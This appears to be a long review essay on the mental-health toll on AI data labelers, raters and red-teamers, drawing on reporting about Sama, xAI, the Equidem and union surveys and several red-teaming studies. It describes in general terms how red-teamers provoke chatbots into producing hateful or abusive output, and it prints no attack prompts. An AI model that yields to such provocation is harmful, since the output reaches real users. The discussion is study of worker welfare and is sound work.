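In November 2021, OpenAI began sending Sama tens of thousands of text passages, some of which described child abuse, suicide or torture in graphic detail. The two companies signed three contracts worth about $200,000, and Sama divided around three dozen workers into teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

Perrigo interviewed four of these workers, and all four said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions of a scene of bestiality in front of a young child after reading a description of it. He said similar passages came up all week, and that by Friday he was disturbed from thinking about the scene. His visions closely resemble the intrusive images that moderators describe, and suggest that text alone can cause them.

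All four workers said counseling was unhelpful and rare because of the pressure to be productive, and two said they could attend only group sessions. Sama replied that individual and group sessions with licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said it had left pay and mental health care to Sama. It also said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that their exposure to explicit material would be limited.

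Refusing would have been expensive for many of the workers. Junior labelers earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit. Including bonuses, workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama put the workers' pay at $1.46 to $3.74 an hour and said that its fee also covered buildings, equipment and supervisors.

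The project ended after a dispute about images. In February 2022 Sama collected 1,400 pictures for a separate OpenAI project, and a billing document classed some of them as child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted such pictures, blamed a miscommunication and said it had not opened the files. Within weeks Sama canceled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. Sama said it did so because OpenAI's instructions had come to include illegal content. Four employees said their managers had instead attributed the decision to a TIME article about the conditions of Facebook moderators at Sama.

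Most of the labelers moved to lower-paying projects with no bonus, and others lost their jobs. One recalled telling human resources staff that the work "was a way to provide for our families." Ending the exposure therefore created a different stress. Former workers later petitioned Kenya's parliament for stronger protections, according to the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI.

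Perrigo's evidence on pay and content is strong because he saw contracts, payslips and other internal documents. His evidence on health is much weaker because it consists of anonymous accounts from four people, about a ninth of the team, and he cites no clinical assessment of any of them.

### Explicit material at xAI

Business Insider (2025) reported in September that some workers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had encountered AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The company's chatbot, Grok, has a flirtatious female avatar that undresses on command and a "spicy" setting for images and videos. According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* (2025), Business Insider interviewed more than 30 current and former workers. Twelve of them described large volumes of explicit content, including users' requests for sexual abuse images of children.

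Tangermann quotes some of the interviews in *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users*. One former worker quit because of the amount of upsetting material. Another said of the requests, "It actually made me sick." The workers encountered images, videos, audio files and written prompts.

xAI started an internal effort called Project Rabbit to improve Grok's voice conversations, but most of these conversations were soon sexual, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI faced internal controversy over 'Project Rabbit'*. Staff transcribed them, and the company allegedly asked some staff to read semi-pornographic scripts aloud. One former employee called the recordings "audio porn."

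Some workers felt they were eavesdropping on people who didn't know anyone was listening. Moderators rarely have this problem, because public posts are meant for an audience. The discomfort comes from intruding on someone, and it could arise even when a conversation is legal and nonviolent.

xAI had anticipated that the work might be harmful. The Independent reports that the company allegedly asked some employees to sign a waiver accepting that the content might be traumatizing or cause them "psychological stress." A waiver of this kind warns people about the job in general, but it does not tell them which task will contain the material.

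The scale of the problem outside xAI is also unclear. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of online child abuse in the United States, received more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first half of 2025, compared with fewer than 6,000 in the same period of 2024. Companies' reporting practices affect these figures. OpenAI and Anthropic have filed reports, while xAI filed none for 2024. The figures also do not measure how many workers viewed the material.

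Workers described this exposure in 12 of more than 30 interviews, which is good evidence that it was real and not confined to one team member. That proportion, roughly 40%, may not hold for xAI's training staff as a whole, because journalists look for people with something to disclose, and those people often introduce them to others. Apart from the few reactions the workers described, how the exposure affected them over time is unknown.

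### The Equidem interviews

Equidem, an organization that investigates labor abuses, took a broader sample. Its report *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) draws on interviews with 113 data workers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines, although Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Migrant data workers employed by third-party cos. for multinational tech firms* gives the number as 116 and does not list Ghana. The interviews took place between August and October 2024, according to Altiorem's summary, *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*. Of the 113 people, 42 worked for contractors to Meta, 24 for contractors to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and 17 for contractors to OpenAI.

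The study is therefore only partly about AI training. Meta and ByteDance use contractors for social media moderation, and the accounts of extreme speed come mainly from moderators. One in Colombia said he had to get through 700 to 1,000 cases in a normal shift, at 7 to 12 seconds each. Even 1,000 cases at 12 seconds would take only three hours and 20 minutes, which is less than a normal shift, so he may have had other duties, or the seconds may refer to the fastest cases. The figures should not be applied to raters, who often have minutes for a task.

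Workers reported insomnia, panic attacks, depression, suicidal thoughts and dependence on drugs or alcohol. One had lost 15 kilograms in six to eight months. Some said that violent sexual material had left them detached or had harmed their sexuality. Koebler reports that Michael Geoffrey Asia, the Nairobi labeler who annotated pornography, developed insomnia and PTSD and could no longer respond sexually to his wife. But Asia was also writing sexual messages to strangers as a chat operator, so it is unclear from his account how much each job contributed.

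Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* states that 76 workers from Colombia, Ghana and Kenya reported 60 separate incidents of psychological harm. This figure counts incidents, not people, so the share of workers harmed could be lower than 79% (60 of 76). One person who reported anxiety, panic attacks and depression could count three times. If everyone affected reported three problems, 20 people would account for all 60 incidents.

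The study is more useful on how management makes the work harder. Bonuses could make up as much as 70% of pay, so a missed target could cost a worker most of a month's income. Some supervisors threatened people who took more than an hour and a half of wellbeing breaks a week. Others tried to help their teams and faced retaliation. A Kenyan labeler told Equidem that the only way to raise a problem was to talk to the supervisor, and that this had not worked, according to one of its investigators in *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* (2025), a commentary for the Institute for Human Rights and Business.

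OpenAI said it had investigated the claims and found no evidence for them. Meta said it requires contractors to provide trained practitioners on site around the clock, and the labeling platform Remotasks pointed to an anonymous hotline. ByteDance did not respond. The companies' accounts of these services are compatible with the interviews, because the workers mainly complained that they could not use such services freely or that the services did not help.

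*Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report by the Aapti Institute for the German development agency GIZ, describes similar pressures. Former moderators, researchers and labor organizers consulted for the report said that wellness breaks in Indonesia counted against productivity scores or had to be made up with unpaid overtime. In Africa, labelers often did not know what their data was for. Participants also said that NDAs discouraged workers from talking about their health. The report argues that this isolation makes the harm worse, because workers cannot explain to relatives, or even to a therapist, what is troubling them.

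Much of the GIZ report's account of targets and penalties comes from Equidem, so it adds less independent support than it might seem to. This includes the claim that some employers in the Philippines punish a whole team when one member misses a target. If the claim is right, the practice would harm workers by giving them a reason to resent colleagues who need a break.

### Data workers in the United States

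The Communications Workers of America survey, which a union branch for Alphabet workers ran with the advocacy group TechEquity, covers people who work more directly with chatbots. Between April and July 2025, 160 workers completed the survey and 15 of them gave interviews of about an hour. The respondents included search raters, AI trainers and language model evaluators. They worked for 28 contractors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. The organizers tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through workers' networks.

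Seven in ten respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out of such content or move to another project, but 11% said they would be fired if they did not sign. Opting out may mean losing income. A Telus worker who had seen videos of people dying and cats being tortured said that without the sensitive tasks there might be no work.

An employee of the staffing firm Cynet, working on Google projects for GlobalLogic, described task queues that included mutilation, suicide and the sexual abuse of children. Workers needed a team leader's permission to close a task that upset them, and nobody debriefed them afterward. Another worker, who already had complex PTSD, said the worst part was having to keep quiet and continue for fear of dismissal. A former victims' advocate always signed up for these tasks because of that experience, but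 some subjects still made the worker lose faith in humanity.

Some of the strain comes from how employers measure work. Of the respondents, 14% found the standards for staying in the job completely clear, 50% found them somewhat unclear, and 36% found them very unclear. Workers might learn that a task had been rejected without learning why. About 31% had been suspended, usually without pay, and some never received an explanation.

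Many tasks have an "average estimated time," the time the client thinks the task should take. About 69% of respondents had to meet such times, and more than half of those said the times were often too short to do the task accurately. One Telus worker said a video might last three hours when the allotted time was five minutes. A worker who spent ten minutes on it was paid for only five. Another interviewee had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if the attempt failed. This gives workers a financial reason to continue a disturbing task they might otherwise abandon.

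Of those surveyed, 62% said their employer offered no mental health support. Teletherapy was available to 22% and paid "wellness time" to 11%, and 1% had a limit on the time they spent on sensitive content. Only 23% had health insurance through their employer, and therapy in their country is expensive without insurance. Asked what benefits they wanted, 63% chose paid wellness time and 35% chose the ability to opt out of sensitive work. Fewer may have chosen opting out because most could already do so, or because people who need the hours would not use the option.

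Working from home adds to isolation for some people, but it is also why many took the job. Respondents with illnesses or caring duties valued the flexible hours, and some had made friends with colleagues online. Non-disclosure agreements made it harder to leave, because workers could not describe their experience in detail when they applied for other jobs.

### What the accounts reveal about prevalence

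The accounts of four Sama workers show that some labelers read graphic descriptions of abuse, and those of 15 American interviewees show that some raters cannot freely leave a distressing task. Neither group was a random sample of the workforce, so these accounts, like the interviews with moderators, cannot show how common such experiences are.

The American survey gives percentages but has the same problem. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 workers are seriously distressed, and that 8% of them answer a survey, compared with 2% of the others. The researchers would receive 80 replies from distressed workers and 180 from the rest, so 31% of respondents would be distressed, compared with 10% of all workers. A survey can also underestimate distress, for example if an NDA makes distressed workers afraid to answer.

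Questions about facts, such as whether an employer provides therapy, are less vulnerable to this than questions about feelings. Even so, a few contractors employed many of the respondents, and workers with a grievance are more likely to belong to the networks that shared the survey. The report also has careless errors in its figures. It gives the share of independent contractors as 23% in one passage and 19% in another, and describes the 31% who had been suspended as "nearly a quarter."

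Neither Equidem nor the union survey measured symptoms with a clinical questionnaire, and searches of the research databases PubMed and arXiv turn up no study that has done so for raters. *Locating Risk* notes that researchers have paid steady attention to the financial risks of crowd work but much less to how disturbing tasks affect workers' wellbeing. Ryan (2026), in *Trauma behind the algorithm*, concludes that violent content has deeply traumatic effects on workers' emotions, bodies and relationships. But Ryan treats annotators and moderators as one group and uses phenomenology, a philosophical method that describes experience and cannot measure how common it is.

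Researchers have filled the gap with comparisons to other occupations. Zhang and colleagues point to journalists, emergency dispatchers, social workers and detectives who investigate sex trafficking, all of whom may develop trauma symptoms from other people's suffering. These comparisons make harm to raters plausible, but they cannot be used to estimate how common it is because the work differs. A dispatcher hears from a real person in danger and can send help, while a rater may be reading fiction and can only score it.

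*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), a paper on the mental health of red-teamers, misreports a result from the 2024 survey of moderators by Spence and colleagues. The paper gives 93.1% as the share of moderators with moderate to severe distress, but that figure also includes those with milder distress. The correct figure is 34.6%.

The closest available measurement is the high rate of probable depression among the labelers and support staff in Gauthier and colleagues' comparison group. Those workers saw little graphic material, so such material is unlikely to explain the rate. In the union survey, too, 34% of respondents reported a disability, and 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. A study of raters would need to compare those who handle disturbing tasks with colleagues who do harmless ones under the same contract. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effects of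 poverty, insecurity or earlier illness for those of the content.

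## Red-teaming: the strain of playing the attacker

Red-teamers read much of the same material as raters, but they deliberately prompt the chatbot to produce it. If a chatbot writes racist abuse at their request, the abuse is partly their own work. Some researchers believe this can harm people in a way that moderation does not. The idea is plausible, but the evidence comes from a few dozen red-teamers and from comparisons with soldiers, actors and volunteers in virtual reality.

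### Pretend, provoke, record, repeat

Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, divide red-teaming into three parts. The red-teamer takes on the persona of someone who might misuse the model, such as a sex trafficker or a terrorist, works out what that person would try, and judges how harmful the model's answer is. Pendse and colleagues add in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that the red-teamer must document the result and start again.

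Taking on a hostile viewpoint can require research. One red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues about having to "dive into white supremacist blogs" to learn how people there use language, and then going over it with the team. Red-teamers may also have to imagine being the victim, for example when they play a user with a history of eating disorders who asks for diet advice.

Red-teamers then try to provoke the model into producing something horrifying, which counts as success for them but would be bad luck for a moderator. Few other jobs reward people for having worse thoughts than their colleagues. Gillespie and colleagues quote a motto, "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work," that one red-teamer suggested in the Boston Globe.

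Red-teamers have to reread the model's answer closely to document how the model came to produce it and how much damage it could do. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who wrote about their own red-teaming in the Boston Globe in 2024, expected to remember one dead face for far too long.

The work then starts again, and it has no natural end because developers keep releasing models and features. A red-teamer whose team limited its weekly sessions told Zhang and colleagues that they were always overbooked. Software can now generate many of the attacks, but people still have to read the responses. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) used automated attacks, and its researchers still had to read detailed stories of murder, abuse and self-harm. The paper warns that people who review such output face similar exposure to those who red-team by hand.

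### The case that creating harm differs from watching it

Pendse and colleagues, who coined the term "interactional labor" for this cycle, argue that helping to create harmful material changes how people see themselves. Red-teamers may therefore feel guilt or shame as well as the fear and disgust that moderators feel.

Research on this strain draws on the idea of moral injury and on a theory by the psychologist Higgins, which traces distress to a gap between who someone thinks they are and who they think they ought to be. Red-teamers have such a gap if they believe that decent people do not think up ways to groom a child, but have to do so for their work.

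Even if red-teaming causes a different kind of distress than moderation, it doesn't necessarily cause more. Red-teamers have some advantages over moderators. They usually know what they have asked for, so the answer is less of a surprise, and the people in it are often fictional. Some can choose their topics. This control might make the work easier to bear, even if it also makes people feel responsible.

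A direct test would give two groups the same conversations, with one group writing the requests and the other only reading the results. Pendse and colleagues collected no data of their own, and the studies of red-teamers they cite did not make this comparison. The closest evidence is a remark by a red-teamer whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed. This person sometimes sent a model requests from a prepared list and found it reassuring to think, "okay, I didn't come up with this." The model's answers could be just as unpleasant either way, so the relief must have come from not having written the requests. This is only one person's experience, but it fits the theory better than most of the analogies do.

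### Soldiers and slaughterhouse workers

Pendse and colleagues cite several studies of American veterans in which those who had killed in war had more PTSD symptoms than those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the veterans' exposure to violence, which helps separate committing violence from witnessing it. Slaughterhouse workers also have high rates of depression, anxiety and intrusive thoughts, but killing animals may not be the only cause, because their work is also dangerous and often badly paid.

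In both cases, something really dies, whereas a red-teamer sends text to software and knows that no one is being physically hurt. The red-teamer also writes cruel requests so that the developer can stop other people from getting answers to them. Moral injury depends on feeling that you have done something wrong, and someone who fully accepts this reasoning may not feel that way. But a good reason doesn't always prevent guilt, since soldiers can believe that a killing was justified and still suffer from it.

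A red-teamer's reason for writing vile material also depends on somebody fixing the weakness it exposes. Gillespie and colleagues say it is unclear how many of the problems red-teamers find get fixed. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, and some described managers who did not want to hear bad news. One had found a serious flaw in a weather prediction system, and furious leaders ordered the team to stop. Another said the boss had hinted that they should let the blue team, the staff who defend the system, win. When nobody acts on a report, the red-teamer loses the main justification for writing the vile material. This could make moral injury more likely, but researchers have not tested this.

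Content workers are divided about moral injury. Zhang and colleagues held workshops in which 14 of them voted on whether 11 challenges were real, and moral injury was among the three with the weakest agreement. This result counts against the theory, but most of the 14 described themselves as moderators, content designers or annotators. Only one, a volunteer, described their role as testing AI.

### Actors who keep parts of a role

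Acting is a closer match because actors also pretend to be someone else without harming anyone. Pendse and colleagues describe actors who played patients with depression or advanced cancer for medical trainees and began to have similar symptoms in daily life. Other actors had nightmares about their characters' traumas or mistook a character's thoughts for their own. A few reenacted parts of a role while psychotic. A red-teamer who spends months thinking like a racist might also absorb some of the role.

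These case reports show that such things can happen, but not how often. Also, the actors who played patients were pretending to suffer, and it's easier to see how that could lower someone's mood than how pretending to be a trafficker would.

Panero and Winner (2021), in *Rating the Acting Moment*, tested the idea on a small scale by asking 44 acting students and 43 other students to prepare and perform the same monologue, which took less than three minutes on average. They measured dissociation, a sense of detachment from oneself or one's surroundings, before and after the performance. The two groups did not differ at the start, although earlier studies had found more dissociation in actors. After the performance, dissociation rose significantly among the actors but only marginally among the others. The actors also scored higher on parts of an empathy scale and parts of a scale of flow, or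 pleasant absorption in a task.

So even a short performance can make a trained actor feel slightly detached, although the study was too short to show whether the feeling lasted. Raters who watched the recordings did not give higher marks to the actors who dissociated more. If the same is true of red-teaming, a person could write a convincing extremist without dissociating.

Psychologists who study performance generally regard strain from a role as expected and reversible, according to *Persona-mediated dissociation*, a paper on how sex workers separate work from self. They attribute it to a poorly managed boundary between the actor and the character. Too little absorption can also be a problem, because actors who keep monitoring their own reactions find the performance more tiring, which complicates the advice to keep a distance from the persona. *Oxytocin predicts positive affect gains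 in a role-play interaction* notes that actors report both good and bad feelings lasting after a role, an effect psychologists have not studied thoroughly. Actors have customs for leaving a role behind, known as de-roling, which red-teamers mostly lack.

An actor uses voice, face and body and may rehearse one character for weeks, whereas a red-teamer types, often only a sentence or two at a time, and may switch characters several times in an hour. But a play eventually closes, while a red-teamer may go on playing abusers for years. Gillespie and colleagues compare red-teamers to undercover police officers, who can suffer a "loss of self" from regularly breaking rules for a good cause. This comparison probably overstates the danger, because an officer has to deceive real people and may live in the role for months.

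### Electric shocks in virtual reality

Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teaming can be distressing even when red-teamers know the situation isn't real, and they cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments as evidence. In the original experiments, in the 1960s, Milgram told volunteers to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. The stranger was an actor and the shocks were fake, but the volunteers did not know that. In one version, 65% of them continued to the maximum of 450 volts, and almost all showed signs of distress.

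*A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) replaced the stranger with a computer-generated woman, and all 34 participants knew she was not real. For 23 of them, she was visible behind a partition, reacted to the shocks with growing discomfort and eventually protested that she wanted to stop. The other 11 saw her only during a brief introduction and then got her answers as text.

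The people who could see and hear the artificial victim reacted as if she mattered. Six of the 23 stopped before the last of the 20 shocks, and 12 said they had wanted to stop, although five of those 12 knew Milgram's work well. Two later admitted that they had stressed the correct answer when reading out the options, to help her. Their average heart rate rose from 70 beats a minute at rest to 74 at the start of the test and 78 at the end. People evidently still react physically to a victim they know is artificial, which answers the simplest version of the skeptic's objection.

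The text group reacted much less, and it is more relevant to red-teaming because most red-teamers work with text. All 11 participants gave every shock, and only one had wanted to stop. Their heart rate rose from 78 to 82 beats per minute at the start but was back to 79 by the end. Pendse and colleagues write that even these participants had significant stress responses compared with the resting period. This is true of the early rise in heart rate, but starting any unfamiliar task might cause that. The group's skin conductance, a measure of sweating, also changed around the shocks, but Slater and colleagues attribute the peak just after each shock to the buzzing sound that accompanied it. They found no significant change in heart rate around the shocks.

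The experiment does not show that text is harmless, because the woman in the text version never protested. The other group both saw her and heard her object, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. A red-teamer may well read a fictional victim begging for mercy, and nobody in the text group read anything like that.

The experiment also differs from red-teaming in that the participant hurt the virtual character, while in red-teaming the model more often acts as an accomplice who supplies the insult or the plan. Some red-teamers may feel they are mistreating the model, depending on what they believe a model is. The experiment lasted only about ten minutes, and the researchers took care that any distress would pass. A racing heart during a task is very different from an illness that lasts for months.

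### What red-teamers told Zhang and colleagues

Between June and August 2023, Zhang and colleagues collected the first substantial accounts from people who red-team for a living. Only nine of their 67 survey respondents did any red-teaming, and four of those nine did nothing else. Seven of the 22 people they interviewed had red-teamed, and one of those seven had no other content work. The study mostly describes moderators and labelers, though it is often cited as evidence about red-teamers.

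The best-known finding is that the better people were at red-teaming, the worse they could feel about themselves for making the model produce something harmful. In most jobs, people feel more competent and satisfied as they improve, but improving at red-teaming means becoming more convincing as a bad person. Zhang and colleagues based this finding on interviews and written answers. They did not measure people's skill and compare it with self-esteem scores. They also wrote "could feel," but *When Testing AI Tests Us* omits that qualification and presents the finding as a general rule.

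The list of symptoms has the same problem. Pendse and colleagues write that red-teamers report guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts, poor sleep and constant alertness. Zhang and colleagues heard about all of these from content workers in general, and they seldom say which job a survey respondent did. One respondent could no longer watch films or listen to podcasts about crimes against children, and another described the job as "scarring [their] brain for money," but either may have done content work other than red-teaming.

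Across all 67 workers, the survey found fewer problems than these quotations suggest. They rated their sleep between fair and good on average, and nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts were rare. Sleep was worse among people who spent more hours a week with the material (*r* = 0.36) and among those who worked longer without a break from it (*r* = 0.43). Both correlations are moderate, and they could arise because long hours disturb sleep in any job. The survey did not use a clinical scale for PTSD or depression.

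Red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on the material and an hour and a half at a stretch, while 61% of the whole sample spent 30 to 40 hours a week on it. Even so, eight of the nine red-teamers worked with hate speech, and eight with self-harm. The survey was too small to show whether red-teamers were as unwell as moderators after half the hours. If they were, that would strongly support the idea that creating harm is worse for workers than watching it.

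All the respondents reported having access to professional support such as therapy, and 48 of the 67 had used it, but only five of the nine red-teamers had. With so few red-teamers, the gap could be due to chance. Interviewees gave conflicting explanations. One red-teamer did not feel affected enough to go. Another, who red-teamed occasionally, was content to take a walk or play Tetris after a disturbing image, but thought that people who did six hours a day should have to do something like that. A third worker said that the wellbeing sessions were "not for vendors," meaning people employed by contractors. People can also need help without asking for it, as Gillespie and colleagues point out about a public red-teaming event at the 2023 DEFCON hacking conference. More than 2,000 volunteers attacked leading models there, and when nobody used the on-call therapists, organizers took this as a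 sign that the event had been safe.

The evidence that red-teaming damages people comes mainly from three papers, those by Zhang, Gillespie and Pendse, and Jina Suh of Microsoft Research is an author of all three. The two later papers rely heavily on the first, so together they provide one small set of interviews and two developments of its argument rather than three independent findings.

### Forty-five minutes of attacking one's own group

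One red-teamer interviewed by Zhang and colleagues wanted diverse teams but worried about the long-term effect of repeatedly seeing offensive claims about one's own group. Kim and colleagues studied this situation in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, the only study here that measured people's state of mind just before and after they attacked a model.

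The stereotype concerns *jibangdae*, a derogatory Korean term for universities outside the Seoul area. Many South Koreans assume that graduates of these universities are less able, and this affects hiring, friendships and marriage. The prejudice is easy to defend as a judgment of merit, so outsiders may not recognize it as prejudice. This is one reason to have the people it targets test chatbots for it.

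The researchers advertised on two online forums and heard from 117 people. They asked applicants about their experiences of the stereotype and screened them for symptoms of trauma. They excluded seven people who showed signs of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep or constant alertness, and told them where to find counseling. They chose 20 of the remaining applicants, aged 19 to 38 and mostly women. Each received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours.

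After 20 minutes of training, the participants had 45 minutes to make a chatbot of their choice produce harmful statements about people like themselves. One asked to stop ten minutes early. Together they made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful. They kept a full record of each conversation, rated the harm and explained the rating. They filled in the same questionnaires before and after the task.

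| Measure | Change after the task | Size of change (*d*) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress at that moment | Rose | 1.08 | < 0.001 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 | < 0.001 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Collective self-esteem | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | 0.27 | 0.241 |
| Positive feelings | No significant change | 0.08 | 0.708 |

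Here *d* is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, so even a small rise can give a large *d* if it is similar for nearly everyone. The last two values are calculated from the *t* statistics that Kim and colleagues report.

The rises in distress and negative feelings are very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for a fall in collective self-esteem (how people value a group they belong to and think others value it) is weaker. Its *p*-value was only just below 0.05, and the researchers made ten such comparisons, counting the subscales. If nothing had really changed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05 would be about 40%.

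Kim and colleagues report that collective self-esteem fell while individual self-esteem stayed stable, and suggest that participants protected their view of themselves. That may be right, but individual self-esteem also fell slightly, and a change that small is hard to detect in a study of 20 people. People who reported putting more effort into the task tended to lose more individual self-esteem (*r* = −0.58). Those who felt more frustrated had a larger rise in negative feelings (*r* = 0.54), and those who were happier with their own university had a smaller rise in distress.

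These correlations concern effort rather than success, so they do not confirm the earlier finding that good red-teamers can feel worse about themselves. Kim and colleagues do not report that people with more successful attacks became more distressed.

In interviews afterward, participants described mixed feelings. One was hurt by the answers and sad about her situation but proud of having succeeded. Another said she had succeeded so well that it made her angry. Failure could be comforting, because a chatbot that refused to insult graduates of regional universities seemed to be on their side. But one man who failed every time felt ashamed of repeatedly trying to get a machine to agree that he was inferior. One participant felt guilty about using other people's experiences of discrimination in her requests, which is the closest thing in the study to moral injury.

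Several participants took the chatbot's answers as evidence of what people really think. "It feels like the whole world is speaking to me," one said, because the model had learned from society at large. This could make a chatbot's insult worse than one from a stranger online, whom the reader can dismiss as one unpleasant person. Participants also found realistic, human-sounding answers more harmful. If this is true of other red-teamers, the work may become harder as models write better.

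Five of the 20 participants had reactions that worried the researchers enough to recommend follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and stopped contesting what the chatbot said about her. Two felt hurt and tense, as though their futures might not turn out well, and two others felt drained and ashamed. Yet 14 of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short and were disappointed to stop. Many were glad to talk about a subject they usually avoided. They felt they had a skill that outsiders lacked and were protecting others from the same treatment. Some planned to be more critical of AI.

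Neither the enthusiasm nor the distress is a reason to dismiss the other. People often value experiences that upset them, and in the questionnaires positive feelings stayed about the same while negative ones rose. Wanting to continue is also ambiguous, since a person who hasn't yet succeeded at a hard task may just want more time to finish it.

The most serious weakness is the lack of a control group, so the rise in distress could have come from provoking the insults, from reading them, or from spending 45 minutes on a demanding task while thinking about discrimination. A group that only read the finished conversations would have tested whether provoking insults is more distressing than reading them. A group that provoked stereotyped insults about other people would have shown how much the personal connection mattered.

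Participants filled in the second set of questionnaires right after the task, when distress was probably near its peak, and before a meditation break and a debriefing. The researchers offered contact details for free counseling for a week afterward, and no one reported lasting distress. But the researchers did not repeat the questionnaires later, so they would have missed anyone who felt worse and said nothing.

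The selection of participants could bias the results in either direction. Excluding people with signs of trauma probably made the task look safer than it would be for an unscreened workforce, but the researchers also looked for people the stereotype had hurt, who may react more strongly than most. None of the participants was doing the work as a job, with a quota and another session to expect the next day. Kim and colleagues suggest that repeated sessions could have far more serious consequences. People can also get used to the work, though, and one session cannot show which effect would be stronger.

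### Crowdworkers who reported little distress

The AI developer Anthropic had published more reassuring results in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). About 300 crowdworkers tried to make chatbots "behave badly." Anthropic let them choose their own topics and told them to stay within what they personally could tolerate. A smaller group then read and labeled some of the conversations. Anthropic asked this second group to rate how the task had made them feel, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very").

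The averages for unpleasant feelings were close to zero: 0.31 for upset, 0.24 each for ashamed, nervous and afraid, and 0.16 for hostile. Positive or neutral feelings scored higher, with 1.73 for attentive, 1.33 for active, 1.02 for alert, 0.98 for determined and 0.92 for inspired. Some workers added comments such as "These tasks are so fun." But even attentive scored below the middle of the scale, so the workers seem to have been calm and mildly engaged more than enthusiastic.

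The survey asked about reading other people's attacks, not making them, although Pendse and colleagues cite it as a case in which red-teamers felt positive about red-teaming. It didn't measure the guilt of playing an attacker, so it belongs with the evidence on raters. If anything, it suggests that reading such conversations can be fairly easy under good conditions, as one would expect if the strain came from creating them. But the conditions were unusually good. Anthropic paid these workers at least $20 an hour with no quota, let them preview and skip conversations, and talked to them daily in a shared chat.

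The survey was also small and informal, with 49 responses from 15 people. Ganguli and colleagues sent it by hand through the chat, and replies were sporadic. The workers may have wanted to please the researchers who were paying them, and those who disliked the task may have left or not replied. An average near zero could hide one person who was badly upset.

Google DeepMind's *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) asked people who had attacked a model how the task affected their wellbeing. In two pilots with 120 raters, seven said it had affected them less than similar tasks without harmful language, and seven said the effect was about the same. The other 106 did not think they had seen any harmful language, so the pilots can't show how people feel when an attack works. In another of the project's tasks, 13 of 209 raters (6.2%) reported a worse effect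 than from similar work without harmful language, compared with 62.3% in an earlier study of people who labeled toxic text.

These results are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues. Anthropic's readers and DeepMind's raters were not searching for insults about themselves, and many of them saw little that was disturbing. The chatbots of 2022 were also less fluent than today's. The two companies measured how people felt about a task overall, while Kim and colleagues used the more sensitive method of measuring how feelings changed during it. The studies suggest that whether red-teaming is distressing depends on how disturbing the chatbot's response is and how personally it affects the person who provoked it.

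### Who gets the worst material

Unlike Anthropic's crowdworkers, many employees cannot avoid a subject. In *Organization Matters*, a woman who red-teamed for a Chinese technology company said that most of the red-teamers were men when she joined, but that the company gradually moved all testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women and sent new female red-teamers straight to it. A male colleague who had already resigned told her that the images had affected his sex life, and their manager said the work was bad for men's health. Michael Geoffrey Asia, who annotated pornography in Nairobi, described a similar effect on his own sex life.

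Ren, Cheon and Li write that managers saw women as more "stable" and less likely to quit. The managers apparently did not consider how the women reacted to the images. Colleagues also seemed less uncomfortable when a woman presented pornographic results to the team than when a man did, which gave the company another reason to keep the arrangement. The arrangement only moved the exposure to workers who were less likely to complain, or whose complaints managers were less likely to expect, without reducing the amount of disturbing material that people had to look at.

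This account comes mainly from one woman at one company, and only two of the 17 people interviewed were women. It shows that such a shift can happen, but not that it is common. The researchers also did not measure whether the women became unwell. If the women did, a survey of the company's current male staff would miss it, and the men would look healthier than before.

Rank matters as well as gender. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Junior staff and interns are poorly placed to refuse a task or to insist that someone fix the problems they find. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support, so red-teamers relied on each other or kept quiet. Relying on each other could also do harm, because showing a colleague a disturbing result exposes the colleague to it too.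 One red-teamer felt responsible for "the mental harm" done to others on the team.

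## Emotional attachment to the models workers test

Some users grow fond of a chatbot, miss it when it is unavailable and grieve when the company replaces it. People who test models for a living may spend as many hours with them as the most devoted users, so they could form similar bonds. The published evidence that they do consists of a few remarks by AI companies and some news items, none of which describes a worker who was harmed. The best indirect evidence comes from two large trials in which researchers paid ordinary people to talk to a chatbot for a month.

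### How a bond with a chatbot forms

According to attachment theory, children learn to trust others and to calm themselves when a caregiver responds to their feelings. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) applies this idea to adults who use companion chatbots. A chatbot replies at once, picks up on the user's mood and never seems tired of listening. The user confides something, gets a sympathetic answer and confides more. Earlier studies, which relied heavily on users' own accounts, followed users over time and found that their bonds with chatbots develop much as friendships do.

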